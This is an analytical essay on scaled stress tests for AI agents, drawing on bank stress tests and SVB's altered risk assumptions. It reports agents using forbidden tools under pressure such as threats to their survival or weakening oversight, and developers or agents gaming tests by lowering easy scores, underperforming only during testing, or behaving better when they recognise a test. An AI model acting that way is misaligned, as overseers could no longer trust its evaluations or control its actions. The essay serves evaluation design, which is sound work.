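The main objection to all these tests is that nobody adds random noise to the weights of a model in use. The results matter only if they predict the effects of something that does happen, such as fine-tuning (further training, often on a company's own data), compression or ordinary use.

Peng and colleagues claim that VISAGE predicts how well safety survives fine-tuning, but they compared only two models. After training on 10 harmful examples, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 85.2 percent of requests and Vicuna to 89.2 percent. After 100 examples, the figures were 95.4 and 96.7 percent. Llama 2 had the better VISAGE score and did slightly better each time, but fine-tuning left both models unsafe. Llama 2 had also been safer before any noise or fine-tuning, so the ordinary test predicted the same order.

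Noise is a poor guide to fine-tuning, probably because fine-tuning doesn't move the weights in a random direction. Chen and colleagues compared several directions and found that every ability collapsed at the smallest step along the worst one they could find. Fine-tuning on data similar to the model's original training data had much the same effect as random noise, while a general instruction dataset led to an earlier and sharper decline. With harmful data, safety collapsed quickly but the other abilities survived. *LoX* (2025) likewise found that a safety-trained Llama 2 model stayed safe only within a narrow range along the directions of fine-tuning, so even harmless training data could push it out of that range.

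Chen and colleagues also offer a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a model with noise of size σ gives safe answers with probability p. If fine-tuning then moves the weights by a total distance D, the fine-tuned model with the same noise will give safe answers with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. Chen and colleagues report a p of at least 0.9 for Qwen2.5-7B at a σ of 0.003. If D is also 0.003, the guaranteed probability is 61 percent, and if D is 0.006 it is only 24 percent. But D combines the changes to some 7 billion weights, and by the same measure the noise itself moves the model by about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 250. The guarantee therefore becomes useless at distances tens of thousands of times smaller than the noise. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it is loose.

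There is better evidence that noise and fine-tuning do similar damage to general ability. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that the longer developers train a model, the more both noise and later fine-tuning harm its text predictions. Chen and colleagues also trained a 127-million-weight model to tolerate noise, and it then lost less of its ability during fine-tuning. The models in both studies were tiny, though, and their results conflict on longer training, which widened the flat stretch in Chen and colleagues' experiment.

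Compression may be a better match, because it often means rounding the weights, and rounding errors look fairly random. Rounding every weight to the nearest 0.01 produces a typical error of about 0.003. If such errors act like noise, Qwen's coding score should fall from 0.88 to about 0.80. A tester could check this by rounding the weights and rerunning the benchmark.

Removing weights is another way to compress a model, but in *Fragility, Robustness and Antifragility in Deep Learning*, Pravin, Martino and colleagues (2023) removed them from small image classifiers in graded steps to find out which ones mattered. They cite Taleb and Douady and call weights "antifragile" if removing them improves accuracy. This measures whether accuracy rises or falls compared with a baseline, not whether losses accelerate, so it provides little evidence about H.

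The weights don't change in ordinary use, but Chen and colleagues argue that a model that tolerates changes to its weights should also tolerate small changes to its prompts, because both can have the same effect on the model's first layer. Their argument covers only very slight prompt changes, such as replacing a word with the same word preceded by a space. Noise can also help a model resist deliberate attack. When Peng and colleagues used prompts designed to get round the models' safety training, some slightly noisy versions were much safer than the originals.

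Testing with weight noise also requires access that most buyers don't have. The tester must be able to change the weights but doesn't need to read them, so a developer could run the test for an outside evaluator without handing over the model. A company that uses a model over the internet can't run the test. Tice and colleagues' procedure also requires running a benchmark about 500 times, which Taylor and colleagues consider too expensive for long agent tasks.

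## Can a scaled test be gamed too?

Banks and their supervisors already use a scaled test with a single stressor, interest rates. A bank estimates what it would be worth if rates rose by one percentage point, by two, and sometimes by more, so its results are points on one response curve. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies, ran this test for years. When the results exceeded the bank's own limits, it changed the test's assumptions.

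### How a rate-shock test works

The test's main measure is the economic value of equity, which is the present value of everything the bank owns minus the present value of everything it owes. When rates rise, bonds that pay a low fixed rate lose value. Deposits can offset part of this loss. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay little or nothing, the bank keeps a cheap source of funds, which becomes more valuable as other borrowing gets more expensive.

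In its annual report for 2021, SVB estimated how an immediate change in all interest rates would affect its equity value:

| Change in rates (percentage points) | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equity value ($ million) | 21,904 | 20,672 | 17,799 | 14,950 |

If the test is centred on a one-point rise, H is only about +$12 million, because the second point costs almost exactly as much as the first. Taleb and colleagues would call that "robust", although the bank would lose 27.7 percent of its value in a two-point rise. If the test is centred on the existing level of rates, H is about −$820 million, because the bank would gain much less from a fall in rates than it would lose from an equal rise.

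### How SVB shrank its measured loss

SVB tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put most of its new deposits into long-term securities. According to the *Executive Summary* of the Federal Reserve's review of the bank's failure (2023), SVB had been breaching its own limits on long-term rate risk on and off since 2017, so the test was giving a correct warning. SVB's risk committee heard about the breaches, but there is no evidence that the full board did.

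The bank then lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits in April 2022, according to *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's review. This roughly means it treated the deposits as longer-term debt at a fixed rate.

To see the effect of such a change, suppose a bank owns $100 billion of bonds that lose 5 percent of their value when rates rise by one point, and owes $90 billion to depositors. If the bank treats the deposits as two-year debt, their value falls by about 2 percent, or $1.8 billion, and the bank's net loss is $3.2 billion. If it treats them as four-year debt, their value falls by $3.6 billion and the measured net loss is $1.4 billion, less than half as much, even though the bank has sold no bonds.

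An assumption about deposit rates can even reverse the result. In an example from Liberty Street Economics (2023), a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, a rise in interest rates increases a traditional bank's equity value if its deposit rates move by 25 percent of the change in market rates, but reduces it if they move by 75 percent.

The Federal Reserve doesn't report how far SVB's measured loss fell, but it considers the change poorly supported. SVB had little historical data, many of its deposits were new, and depositors tend to move their money sooner when rates rise quickly. These earlier withdrawals affect the shape of the loss curve as well as its slope. If deposits offer less protection the further rates rise, the bank's true losses accelerate, and a model that assumes depositors will stay won't show this. SVB breached its limits again when customers moved money into accounts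 that paid interest.

Meanwhile, the bank's real exposure was getting worse. SVB began removing its hedges against rising rates in March 2022 and had removed them all by July. The Federal Reserve OIG (2023), the central bank's inspector general, puts the unrealised losses on SVB's securities at about $1.6 billion at the end of 2021 and $17.7 billion at the end of 2022. Shareholders' equity was $16.2 billion at the start of 2022.

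SVB also changed its liquidity test, which estimated whether it could meet withdrawals in a crisis. According to the Federal Reserve, the test showed a shortfall of roughly $18 billion over 30 days at the end of August 2022. In October, SVB changed its assumptions about loan commitments and payments within the day, which cut the amount it needed by about $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. Together, these changes were worth more than two-thirds of the August shortfall, but they brought in no cash. This test used a fixed scenario, but SVB's method was the same.

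On February 24, 2023, SVB published an annual report without the equity-value measure. Bloomberg Law found that the bank had included it for ten years and gave no reason for dropping it. Two weeks later, depositors withdrew over $40 billion in a day, and on March 10 the state regulator closed the bank.

SVB's motives are less certain than its actions. The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* states that the bank changed its assumptions "to reduce how these risks were measured", but the chapter on supervision finds management's intent unclear for the liquidity test. Romer's *Juice the Profits* quotes a Washington Post article in which two anonymous former employees said that executives had changed the rate model over the objections of some staff. Whatever the motive, the changes improved the test results without making the bank safer.

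SVB could do this because it owned the model that produced the curve. Testing more severity levels wouldn't have helped, since the same assumption about deposits affected all of them. Comparing the model's forecasts with what later happened was more useful. In November 2022, supervisors told SVB its simulations were unreliable because they had predicted rising interest income while actual income was falling. The bank had not been making such comparisons itself.

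Someone also has to act on a good test's results. According to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*, an internal report for the last quarter of 2021 already showed that SVB was over its equity-value limits. Supervisors considered a full examination of SVB's interest-rate risk in 2022 but put it off until the third quarter of 2023.

An AI developer that runs its own scaled test has some of the same freedom, even though it tests a real system. It can choose how many times the agent may retry a failed call, what instructions the agent gets and which results to publish.

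### From needles to NoLiMa

Tests of how well AI models find information in long texts show what happens when developers have known the stressor for years. The stressor is the amount of surrounding text. The best-known version is the "needle in a haystack" test, which *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) credits to Kamradt in 2023. The tester hides a sentence in a long document, asks the model about it, and repeats this with longer documents and different hiding places. In a common version, the sentence recommends eating a sandwich in a San Francisco park.

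Some of the strongest models of 2023, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, had trouble with the test. In April 2024, *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* reported near-perfect results for FILM-7B, a model with only 7 billion weights, but warned that these results might overstate the model's ability. The answer comes straight after words that also appear in the question, so a model can find those words and read what follows. *One Thousand and One Pairs* adds that the hidden sentence is easier to find because it is unrelated to the text around it.

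Some of the progress was real. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes a model that couldn't find the needle in longer documents until its developers trained it to handle texts of up to 32,000 tokens. It then found the needle at almost every position in texts of up to about 34,000 tokens, so it had clearly learned to use longer texts, at least for finding a sentence that stands out.

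The NoLiMa test (Modarressi et al., 2025) removes the matching words. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the hidden sentence is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to use the fact that the opera house is in Dresden.

This is still hard for small models. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (November 2026) gives these NoLiMa scores for two small Qwen models. The middle row shows one of them with a technique that changes how the model handles word positions, depending on the question.

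| Accuracy (percent) | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the technique | 56.5 | 54.9 | 43.8 | 29.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

Larger models may do much better. But these scores are already low at 4,000 tokens, so the kind of question accounts for much of the difficulty. The kind of question also affects how far scores fall as the text gets longer. On another long-text task in the same paper, the two unmodified models lost only 9 to 10 points between 4,000 and 32,000 tokens, compared with about 20 and 27 points on NoLiMa.

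The result also depends on the kind of surrounding text. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context* (2025), GPT-4o kept 99.8 percent of its normal accuracy after 32,000 tokens of unrelated text, and 99.6 percent after 64,000. After 32,000 tokens of earlier questions and answers on other subjects, with the task stated only at the top, it kept 71 percent. Repeating the task brought its accuracy back to normal. A developer who chooses the filler could therefore report an almost flat response curve for a model that does much worse in a long conversation.

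A tester can separate real improvement from fitting the test by keeping the length the same and changing the wording, the filler or the type of question. A general improvement in reading long texts should survive these changes. The near-perfect needle scores probably reflect a real but narrow skill, and developers could have achieved them without cheating. Even perfect retrieval isn't enough for many uses, because a longer text can lower performance on its own, as *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports.

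Newer tests block more of the shortcuts. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) extends NoLiMa to a million characters and requires the model to cite the lines that support its answer. In one version, a second hidden sentence contradicts common knowledge, so a model that relies on what it learned in training may answer incorrectly.

### Training on the announced stressor

If a tester announces that a growing share of tool calls will fail during a test, a developer can train its agent on failing tool calls. This isn't necessarily gaming, because customers whose databases fail in the same way get a better agent.

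An agent games a scaled test when it learns something that works only in the test. For example, simple retrying would have worked against Ye and colleagues' independent faults but not in a long outage.

A tester can check for gaming with a related stressor that the developer didn't expect. Suppose an agent scores 0.90, 0.82 and 0.50 at three rates of random failure, and after training it scores 0.90, 0.88 and 0.86. If its scores during continuous outages of increasing length remain at 0.90, 0.82 and 0.50, it has mostly learned to retry.

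### Lowering the easy score

H can also improve because a system has got worse. Suppose a developer changes an agent so that its scores at three stress levels go from 0.90, 0.82 and 0.50 to 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50. The agent is now worse at two levels and better at none, but its H has risen from −0.12 to (0.60 + 0.50)/2 − 0.55 = 0.

Other measures of robustness have the same weakness:

| | Old agent | New agent |
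|---|---|---|
| H | −0.12 | 0 |
| Harsh score divided by mild score | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Largest drop between levels | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Average score | 0.74 | 0.55 |

Only the average score reveals that the new agent is worse. This is another reason to publish the score at every level beside H.

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, comes close to the same conclusion. Reynolds proposes an index of whether an AI system keeps the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses under stress. A system that lost half its score in every subject would get a perfect result, so Reynolds requires testers to also report the average score under stress divided by the ordinary average. This ratio reveals the loss, but a developer can raise it too by lowering the ordinary average.

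This problem appears in the NoLiMa results, where a buyer who looked only at H would choose Qwen3-4B, the weakest of the three options. Centred on 8,000 tokens, with a step of one doubling, H is −0.95 points for Qwen2.5-7B and +1.05 for Qwen3-4B, although Qwen3-4B scores lower at every length. The technique in the middle row raises Qwen2.5-7B's scores by 12 to 22 points but lowers its H to −4.75.

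A developer has a reason to lower the scores on easy tasks only if something important depends on H alone, such as a contract that requires an H of at least −0.05. Customers would normally notice an agent that fails easy tasks. But the agent could underperform only during the test, so the tester should compare its scores on easy tasks with its results on similar tasks outside the test. The same flattening can happen by accident, for instance if a new safety filter blocks many easy requests.

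### Recognising the harsh test

Evaluation awareness can distort the harsh end of the curve more than the mild end, because severe conditions are often strange. A customer-service agent might see a few failed calls on an ordinary day, but it would rarely see 60 percent of them fail while the company's founder threatens it with bankruptcy. If this makes the agent suspect a test and behave better, the harsh end of its curve will make it look safer than it is.

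Suppose an agent would really break a rule in 2, 10 and 30 percent of cases at three increasing levels of pressure. Its H is +6 points, which is a bad sign because it means that harm accelerates as pressure rises. If the agent recognises half of the harshest cases as tests and behaves perfectly in those, the measured rates are 2, 10 and 15 percent. H then falls to −1.5 points, which makes the growth in harm appear to slow down.

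Reporting all three scores doesn't solve this, because the harsh score is wrong. A tester could look in the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, and report how often they appear at each level. If they become much more common as the test gets harsher, the curve isn't reliable at the harsh end. Finding no such signs is weaker evidence that the curve is reliable, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

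### Drawing the stressor by lottery

One remedy, suggested by Reynolds, is to announce the general kinds of stress but choose the particular ones at random for each evaluation. The developer might know that the test will include a delay, a loss of tools and some reworded questions, but not which delay, which tools or which wording. After the test, the tester publishes the random seeds (the numbers that determined the choices) so that others can check the selection.

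This is a good defence against training for particular test items, as long as there are many possible draws. Reynolds lists only three delays (one day, three days and a week), and a developer could easily prepare for all of them. If the tester can choose any failure rate, any mix of errors and outages, and any start time, preparing for every case is much closer to building a reliable agent.

The draw also has to be fair and secret beforehand. For some items, Reynolds's protocol has testers register the seeds publicly before testing begins, which would let a developer work out the choices in advance. If testers instead published the seeds afterwards, they could try many and keep a convenient one. Taking the seeds from a public lottery held after the developer has handed over the system would avoid both problems.

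Random draws make results harder to compare, because one system may get an easier draw than another. Using the same draw for every system in a round mostly solves this, but results are still hard to compare between years, as they are with the Federal Reserve's changing recession scenarios. Reynolds's proposal contains only illustrative data, so it isn't known how well the lottery works in practice. The lottery also doesn't stop a developer from lowering the easy scores, and Reynolds accepts that determined developers will still find ways to game the test.

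### Hidden levels and outside testers

A tester can also announce the stressor but keep its severity levels secret. This works best against preparation that stops at a known point. A model that has learned to handle 32,000 tokens may do well in a test that ends there but fail at 64,000. The tester should change the levels each time, since publishing the results reveals the old ones. Secrecy is less useful against training that covers the whole range. It also wouldn't have exposed SVB's deposit assumption, which lowered the measured loss at every level.

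SVB's case is a strong argument for having outsiders run the test. An outside tester who controls the stressor, the settings and the scoring can prevent a developer from choosing easy filler text or leaving out a bad result.

Outside testers also need to be sure they are testing the system customers use. A developer could supply a version with more computing power or extra instructions, or change the product after the test. Testers can reduce these risks by buying access through an ordinary customer account, which makes it harder for the developer to treat them differently, and by repeating part of the test after each major update.

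## Can one stressor stand in for a whole suite?

Outside testers with limited time and money could skip most of the suite if systems that cope with one stressor usually cope with others. They could instead raise a single stressor through several levels. Taleb and colleagues did not propose this for banks. They used one recession scenario but varied five stressors separately and then three of them together, so their results show what a supervisor would have missed by choosing only one stressor.

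### Five stressors and twelve banks

The table gives H for three of the banks, with steps of two mean deviations. "Income" is what a bank earns before losses on its loans. In the last column, credit growth, credit losses and income all get worse or better together.

| | GDP growth | Credit growth | Credit losses | Income | Trading income | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank 2 | −0.451 | −0.334 | −0.360 | −2.163 | −0.140 | −12.326 |
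| Bank 6 | −0.025 | −0.011 | 0.000 | −0.466 | −0.720 | −0.685 |
| Bank 11 | +0.097 | −0.198 | +0.037 | −0.016 | 0.000 | −1.670 |

Bank 6 looks fairly safe until its trading income varies. If that income falls by 0.2 percent of total assets, the bank's capital ratio drops by 3.40 points, whereas an equal rise increases it by only 1.96 points. A supervisor who varied only GDP would have had little reason to look at the bank's trading.

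Some of the other stressors are much closer substitutes. Across the 12 banks, the rank correlation between H for GDP and H for credit losses is 0.97. It is 0.87 for credit growth and 0.82 for income, but only 0.54 for trading income. This is probably because GDP drives the first three in the model, so a GDP shock partly tests them too, whereas Taleb and colleagues put the trading losses into the scenario separately. One stressor can apparently stand in for another that it causes, though these figures come from one model and 12 banks.

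### Shocks that arrive together

Varying stressors one at a time also misses the extra damage they do in combination. For two stressors, a good approximation for small steps is

H(both) ≈ H(first) + H(second) + I

I = [f(+,+) − f(+,−) − f(−,+) + f(−,−)]/4

Here f(+,−) is the outcome when the first stressor is at its harsher level and the second at its milder one, and I is the interaction. If a higher outcome is better, a negative I means each stressor does more damage when the other is at its harsher level. Tests that vary only one stressor don't provide enough data to calculate I.

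For Bank 2, the separate values of H for credit growth, credit losses and income add up to −2.857, but the joint value is −12.326. Most of the difference comes from the harsh side, where the three shocks reduce capital by a total of 19.51 points when applied separately and by 33.65 points when applied together. The rest comes from the mild side, where the three improvements add a total of 13.79 points separately but only 9.00 together.

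No bank has 33.65 points of capital to lose, so Bank 2 would have failed long before losing that much. Bank 8 is a more realistic example because it lost only 0.56 points in the original scenario. Its separate values add up to −0.255, and its joint value is −1.040.

For all 12 banks, the joint H is worse than the sum of the three separate values. For Bank 11, that sum is −0.177, but the joint value is more than nine times that. Some of the gap comes from the model's assumptions, such as rising funding costs for weak banks. Still, recessions tend to raise loan losses and reduce income at the same time, so a supervisor has good reason to test the two together.

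### Does robustness carry over in AI systems?

Researchers found this problem in image recognition before they found it in language models. In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on pictures with one distortion became better than people at recognising pictures with that distortion but remained poor with others, even when the two distortions were kinds of random noise that look much the same to a person. In 2020, Taori and colleagues compared about 200 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial distortions predicted little about robustness to natural changes, such as a newly collected set of photographs.

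*AgentPerturb* corrupted language-model agents' information in different places and ways, and found that they too are more vulnerable to some stressors than others. On the professional tasks, several combinations of place and type of corruption did similar damage, with faulty procedures and irrelevant information the worst on average. On the everyday software tasks, information missing from the user's request stood out as the most damaging combination. A tester who picked the worst stressor on one set of tasks would therefore have picked the wrong one for the other.

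The same experiment gives some support to using one stressor as a substitute for another. Corruptions in the same place tended to hurt the same tasks, and they overlapped more than corruptions of the same kind in different places. But each family of corruptions affected its own set of tasks, so even a close substitute would miss some failures.

The effect of a single stressor can also change with the task. Rabanser and colleagues found that rewording barely affected the performance of most of the leading models on airline customer service, but greatly reduced that of several of them on GAIA's web-browsing questions. They suspect that agents are more fragile when they can choose how to solve a task. They also warn that the near-perfect scores for faults come from a narrow range of tests. For example, they didn't test new versions of a service's interface or documents whose layout had changed.

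Identifying the worst stressor in general is harder, because the amounts have no common unit. *StressWeb* (2026) reports that agents tested on websites had an average success rate of 54.3 percent in clean conditions, 49.8 percent with visual noise and 43.0 percent with pop-up windows. Pop-ups may be more damaging than noise, or the testers may have used a larger amount of them. Taleb and colleagues reduced this problem by measuring every stressor in mean deviations. An AI tester could do the same only with records of how often pop-ups and noise occur.

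Gupta's experiment is too small to show much about whether the kind of fault matters. Agents passed 79 of 80 episodes when the only faults were timeouts, 78 when they were incomplete responses and 75 when they were "too many requests" errors. If two faults were equally harmful, a gap as large as the one between 79 and 75 would still occur by chance about one time in five. With a mixture of faults, the agents passed 77, which is about the average of the other three results and so gives little support to Gupta's suggestion that variety may help agents adapt.

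The choice of outcome matters as well as the choice of stressor. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) gave eight models faulty data and statistics during scientific tasks. Their accuracy fell by between 34 and 53 percentage points, but their progress through the steps of the task fell by less than 4. A tester who measured only progress would have concluded that the faulty data hardly affected the models.

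### Six kinds of pressure that rank models alike

PropensityBench, which tests whether agents use a forbidden tool under pressure, provides the best evidence for using a single stressor. Sehwag and colleagues found that agents used the tool at similar average rates under all six kinds of pressure, from 42.8 percent of tasks for offers of power to 49.0 percent for financial losses. The 12 models also ranked in nearly the same order under each kind, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 between any two kinds, calculated from the published rates.

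Part of this agreement comes from the design. Every version of a scenario starts with the same calm stage, and failures there count towards all six rates. The safe tool is also broken in every version, which may matter more than the pressure.

A buyer who used one stressor to choose between two particular models could still choose the wrong one. When oversight was weakening, GPT-4o used the forbidden tool in 55.2 percent of tasks and Llama 3.1 70B in 49.7 percent. When the agent's survival was threatened, the order reversed, with GPT-4o at 35.7 percent and Llama at 59.7 percent.

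The task's subject made a bigger difference than the kind of pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini used the forbidden tool in 4.3 percent of biology tasks and 31.3 percent of cybersecurity tasks. Claude Sonnet 4 used it in 3.7 percent of biology tasks and 21.2 percent of self-proliferation tasks. Applying six kinds of pressure only to biology tasks would have made both models look much safer than they were elsewhere.

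### What a fixed suite does better

This is a strong argument for a suite, because a suite can include scenarios for each specific danger. A developer who needs to know whether a model will help someone make a chemical weapon can't find out by raising the share of failed database calls, or any other pressure, in an office task. Someone has to write scenarios about chemical weapons, and they can then vary the pressure within those scenarios.

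A suite is also useful for decisions that need a threshold. Acharya, Engle and Pierret recount in *Testing Macroprudential Stress Tests* that in the first large US stress test, in 2009, the government required 10 banks to raise a total of $75 billion of capital. It could do this because the test produced a capital ratio for each bank that officials could compare with a minimum. H has no natural minimum, and a bank can't work out from an H of −0.2 how much capital to raise. A supervisor could set a minimum for the capital ratio at one point on the response curve, but that point would then be a fixed scenario.

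A threshold helps only if officials are willing to enforce it. Europe's 2011 bank stress test found a total capital shortfall of €2.5 billion. Five months later, a separate exercise found that banks needed €115 billion of capital, though it was not a stress test and used different rules. Acharya and colleagues think the European authorities avoided a severe test because they had no clear plan for rescuing banks that failed it.

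The third advantage of a suite, which it shares with any test that stays the same, is that testers can repeat it and compare the results over time. Many AI benchmarks allow this until their questions leak into training data. A test with one fixed stressor is just as easy to repeat.

### The case for a few simple measures

A long list of scenarios can also give a false sense of precision. In *The dog and the frisbee*, Haldane and Madouros (2012), both then at the Bank of England, argue that simple rules often work better in a complicated world. For example, a dog catches a frisbee by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant, without solving any equations. International bank rules, by contrast, grew from 30 pages in 1988 to 347 in 2004.

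Their main statistical argument is about overfitting, or mistaking chance patterns in past data for lasting ones. An investor can divide money equally among several assets, or use past returns to calculate the best proportions. One study they cite found that the calculated proportions beat equal shares only with more than 3,000 months of data, or about 250 years. They add that complicated rules encourage people to focus on satisfying the rules, also a common complaint about benchmarks.

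Haldane and Madouros applied this to bank failures. They compared the risk-weighted ratios that regulators rely on with a simple leverage ratio, which divides a bank's capital by its total assets, and concluded that the leverage ratio was the better guide to which large banks failed in the crisis. De Gregorio (2012), in *Comments on The Dog and the Frisbee*, found their evidence persuasive. Aikman et al. later found that simple indicators, such as leverage or the ratio of loans to deposits, often predicted the failure of large banks better than more complex ones. In their simulations, simple methods were more likely to outperform complex ones when data were scarce and extreme events were common.

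The evidence is mixed. In a study of US bank failures around 1990, Estrella and colleagues found that the two ratios predicted failure about equally well over periods of less than two years, but that the risk-weighted ratio did better over longer ones. The United States had a leverage ratio before 2008, but it gave little warning of the crisis. In a reply to Haldane on the economics website VoxEU, the writer argues that supervisors should keep measuring risks in detail. He or she blames the crisis mainly on institutions that failed to detect imbalances and act on them, and much less on the method of setting capital requirements.

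A leverage ratio is a simple measurement of a bank, though, and doesn't involve a stressor. The V-Lab test from Acharya and colleagues is more relevant here because it applies a single shock to every bank, a 40 percent fall in the stock market over six months. It uses public data to estimate how far each bank's shares would fall and how much new capital the bank would then need.

V-Lab and the regulators' tests in the United States and Europe ranked banks quite differently when the regulators' capital shortfalls were based on risk-weighted assets, but similarly when they were based on total assets. In the six months after the 2011 European test, the average risk weight that regulators gave a bank's assets was unrelated to how much its share price moved.

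This is good evidence against risk weights, which banks could exploit. European banks, for example, had concentrated on southern European government bonds that carried a risk weight of zero. It is weaker evidence for using a single shock, because the regulators' tests did better with the same scenarios once the measure of assets changed. Judging the tests by share-price movements also favours a method built from share prices. Acharya and colleagues recommend using both kinds of test, since V-Lab can track banks every week but can't show where a bank's weaknesses are.

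The lesson about overfitting is probably the most useful one for AI. A company with records of five serious agent failures shouldn't use them to calculate the best weights for 20 stress scores. Until the company has far more data, it would be safer to weight the scores equally or use only the worst one.

### Must the test keep changing?

In the position paper *Position*, Jin and Lee (2025) argue against relying on any single fixed test. They treat "We passed *the* robustness test!" as a warning sign, because attackers adapt and the world changes after the test. They want developers to keep testing systems after deployment, invite outsiders to attack those systems, and replace static leaderboards with benchmarks that are updated to cover new dangers.

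In Jin and Lee's theoretical argument, a developer has an imperfect picture of the world and chooses the plan that looks best in it. The "robustness gap" is how much worse this plan does in the real world than the best possible plan would. Jin and Lee use a theorem showing that, in any environment with at least three states and two steps, a distorted picture can make a disastrous plan look best. They conclude that catastrophic surprises are inevitable in complex systems.

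The theorem doesn't fully support the conclusion, because it proves only that a sufficiently bad picture exists, not that every developer has one. A second result puts a lower limit on the gap, but only if the developer has already badly misjudged the chosen plan. Jin and Lee's examples are more convincing than their mathematics. Researchers who already knew about tiny malicious changes to images were later surprised by attacks using physical objects and by attacks hidden in training data.

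Those examples also count against relying on one scaled stressor. The later attacks were of a different kind from the first, so a tester who kept increasing the changes to an image's pixels would not have found them.

Jin and Lee define fragility over time, following the regret-based approach of *Preparing for Black Swans*. A system is fragile if its average gap so far is growing, and antifragile if that average is shrinking. This definition doesn't measure how sharply losses accelerate, and it can give strange results. If the gap is 10 in the first period, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, the running average falls from 10 to 6 to about 5.3, so the system counts as antifragile even though its gap doubled in the last period.

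Jin and Lee admit that the gap is difficult to measure. Changing the test makes it even harder to measure, because a better result could mean that the system has improved or that the new test is easier. An evolving benchmark therefore needs some tasks that stay the same. Jin and Lee's proposal for a public register of known AI vulnerabilities, which developers would check systematically, would help with this. It would in effect be a fixed suite that keeps growing. Their argument is a good reason to keep updating a suite, but not a reason to abandon it.

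### Testing several stressors at several levels

One compromise is to run a suite at more than one severity. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) does this for reasoning problems, with seven kinds of stress at five levels each. One kind adds more and more irrelevant text, another rewords the problem, and another adds instructions that contradict the task. The tester gets a response curve for each kind of stress and can see which curves bend.

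This design can also keep a pass mark. For each named danger, the tester sets the lowest acceptable result and reports the harshest level at which the system still achieves it. A bank supervisor, for example, could report how high unemployment could rise before a bank's capital ratio fell below 4.5 percent.

Separate curves still miss interactions. Suppose a tester varies both the length of an agent's prompts and the share of its database calls that fail, with these invented success rates:

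| | Few failed calls | Some | Many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Medium prompts | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Long prompts | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.66 |

With medium prompts, the score falls in a straight line as more calls fail, so H is zero. With some failed calls, it also falls in a straight line as prompts get longer. But when failed calls and prompt length increase together, the scores are 0.90, 0.82 and 0.66, and H is −0.04. The four corners of the table give the same figure for the interaction: (0.66 − 0.86 − 0.86 + 0.90)/4 = −0.04.

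Gupta's experiment had a grid like this, with three levels of rewording and two fault rates. Success was 96.88 percent with neither stressor and 84.0 percent with both at their highest levels. But Gupta reports the first figure inconsistently, so the interaction can't be calculated reliably from it. Sehwag and colleagues applied their six pressures only one at a time.

The cost of such grids rises quickly. If a suite has 20 scenarios and the tester runs each one 10 times, every combination of levels takes 200 runs:

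| Design | Combinations of levels | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| One stressor at five levels | 5 | 1,000 |
| Two stressors at three levels, fully crossed | 9 | 1,800 |
| Two stressors at five levels, fully crossed | 25 | 5,000 |
| Six stressors at three levels, one at a time and then all together | 15 | 3,000 |
| Six stressors at three levels, one at a time and in every pair | 73 | 14,600 |
| Six stressors at five levels, fully crossed | 15,625 | 3,125,000 |

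For Gupta's short office tasks, 5,000 runs would have cost about $1.25 with Gemini 2.0 Flash and $102 with GPT-4o. If an agent works for hours and each run costs $5, the same number of runs would cost $25,000, and the largest design in the table would cost over $15 million.

The design with 15 combinations requires little testing to check for harmful interactions between stressors, and it is close to what Taleb and colleagues did. If the joint H is much worse than the sum of the separate values, the tester can search for the pair responsible. The check can miss a harmful pair if another pair makes things better, because the two effects may cancel out.

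Pan and colleagues recommend another way to save runs, which engineers call a space-filling design. The tester picks perhaps 50 combinations spread evenly across the possible ones and fits an equation to the results. This works well if performance changes smoothly, but the tester could miss a sudden collapse between two of the chosen combinations.

Interactions are at least easier to measure than curvature. If all the scores are equally noisy and independent, the standard error of the interaction is about 40 percent of the standard error of H. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about a sixth as many runs per combination as detecting curvature of the same size.

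The tester can also use the same number of runs to cover more scenarios, running 100 scenarios twice each instead of 20 scenarios 10 times each. If the scenarios are a random sample whose difficulty ranges evenly from impossible to trivial, this reduces the standard error of the score at each level from about 0.07 to 0.04. For named dangers, the 10 repeats may be better, because the tester wants to know how often the agent fails in those particular scenarios.

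A company can use its own records to find which stressors tend to occur together, so it doesn't need to test every combination. If its database fails most often on busy days, when customers also send longer and angrier messages, the first combination to test is a database failure with long, angry messages.
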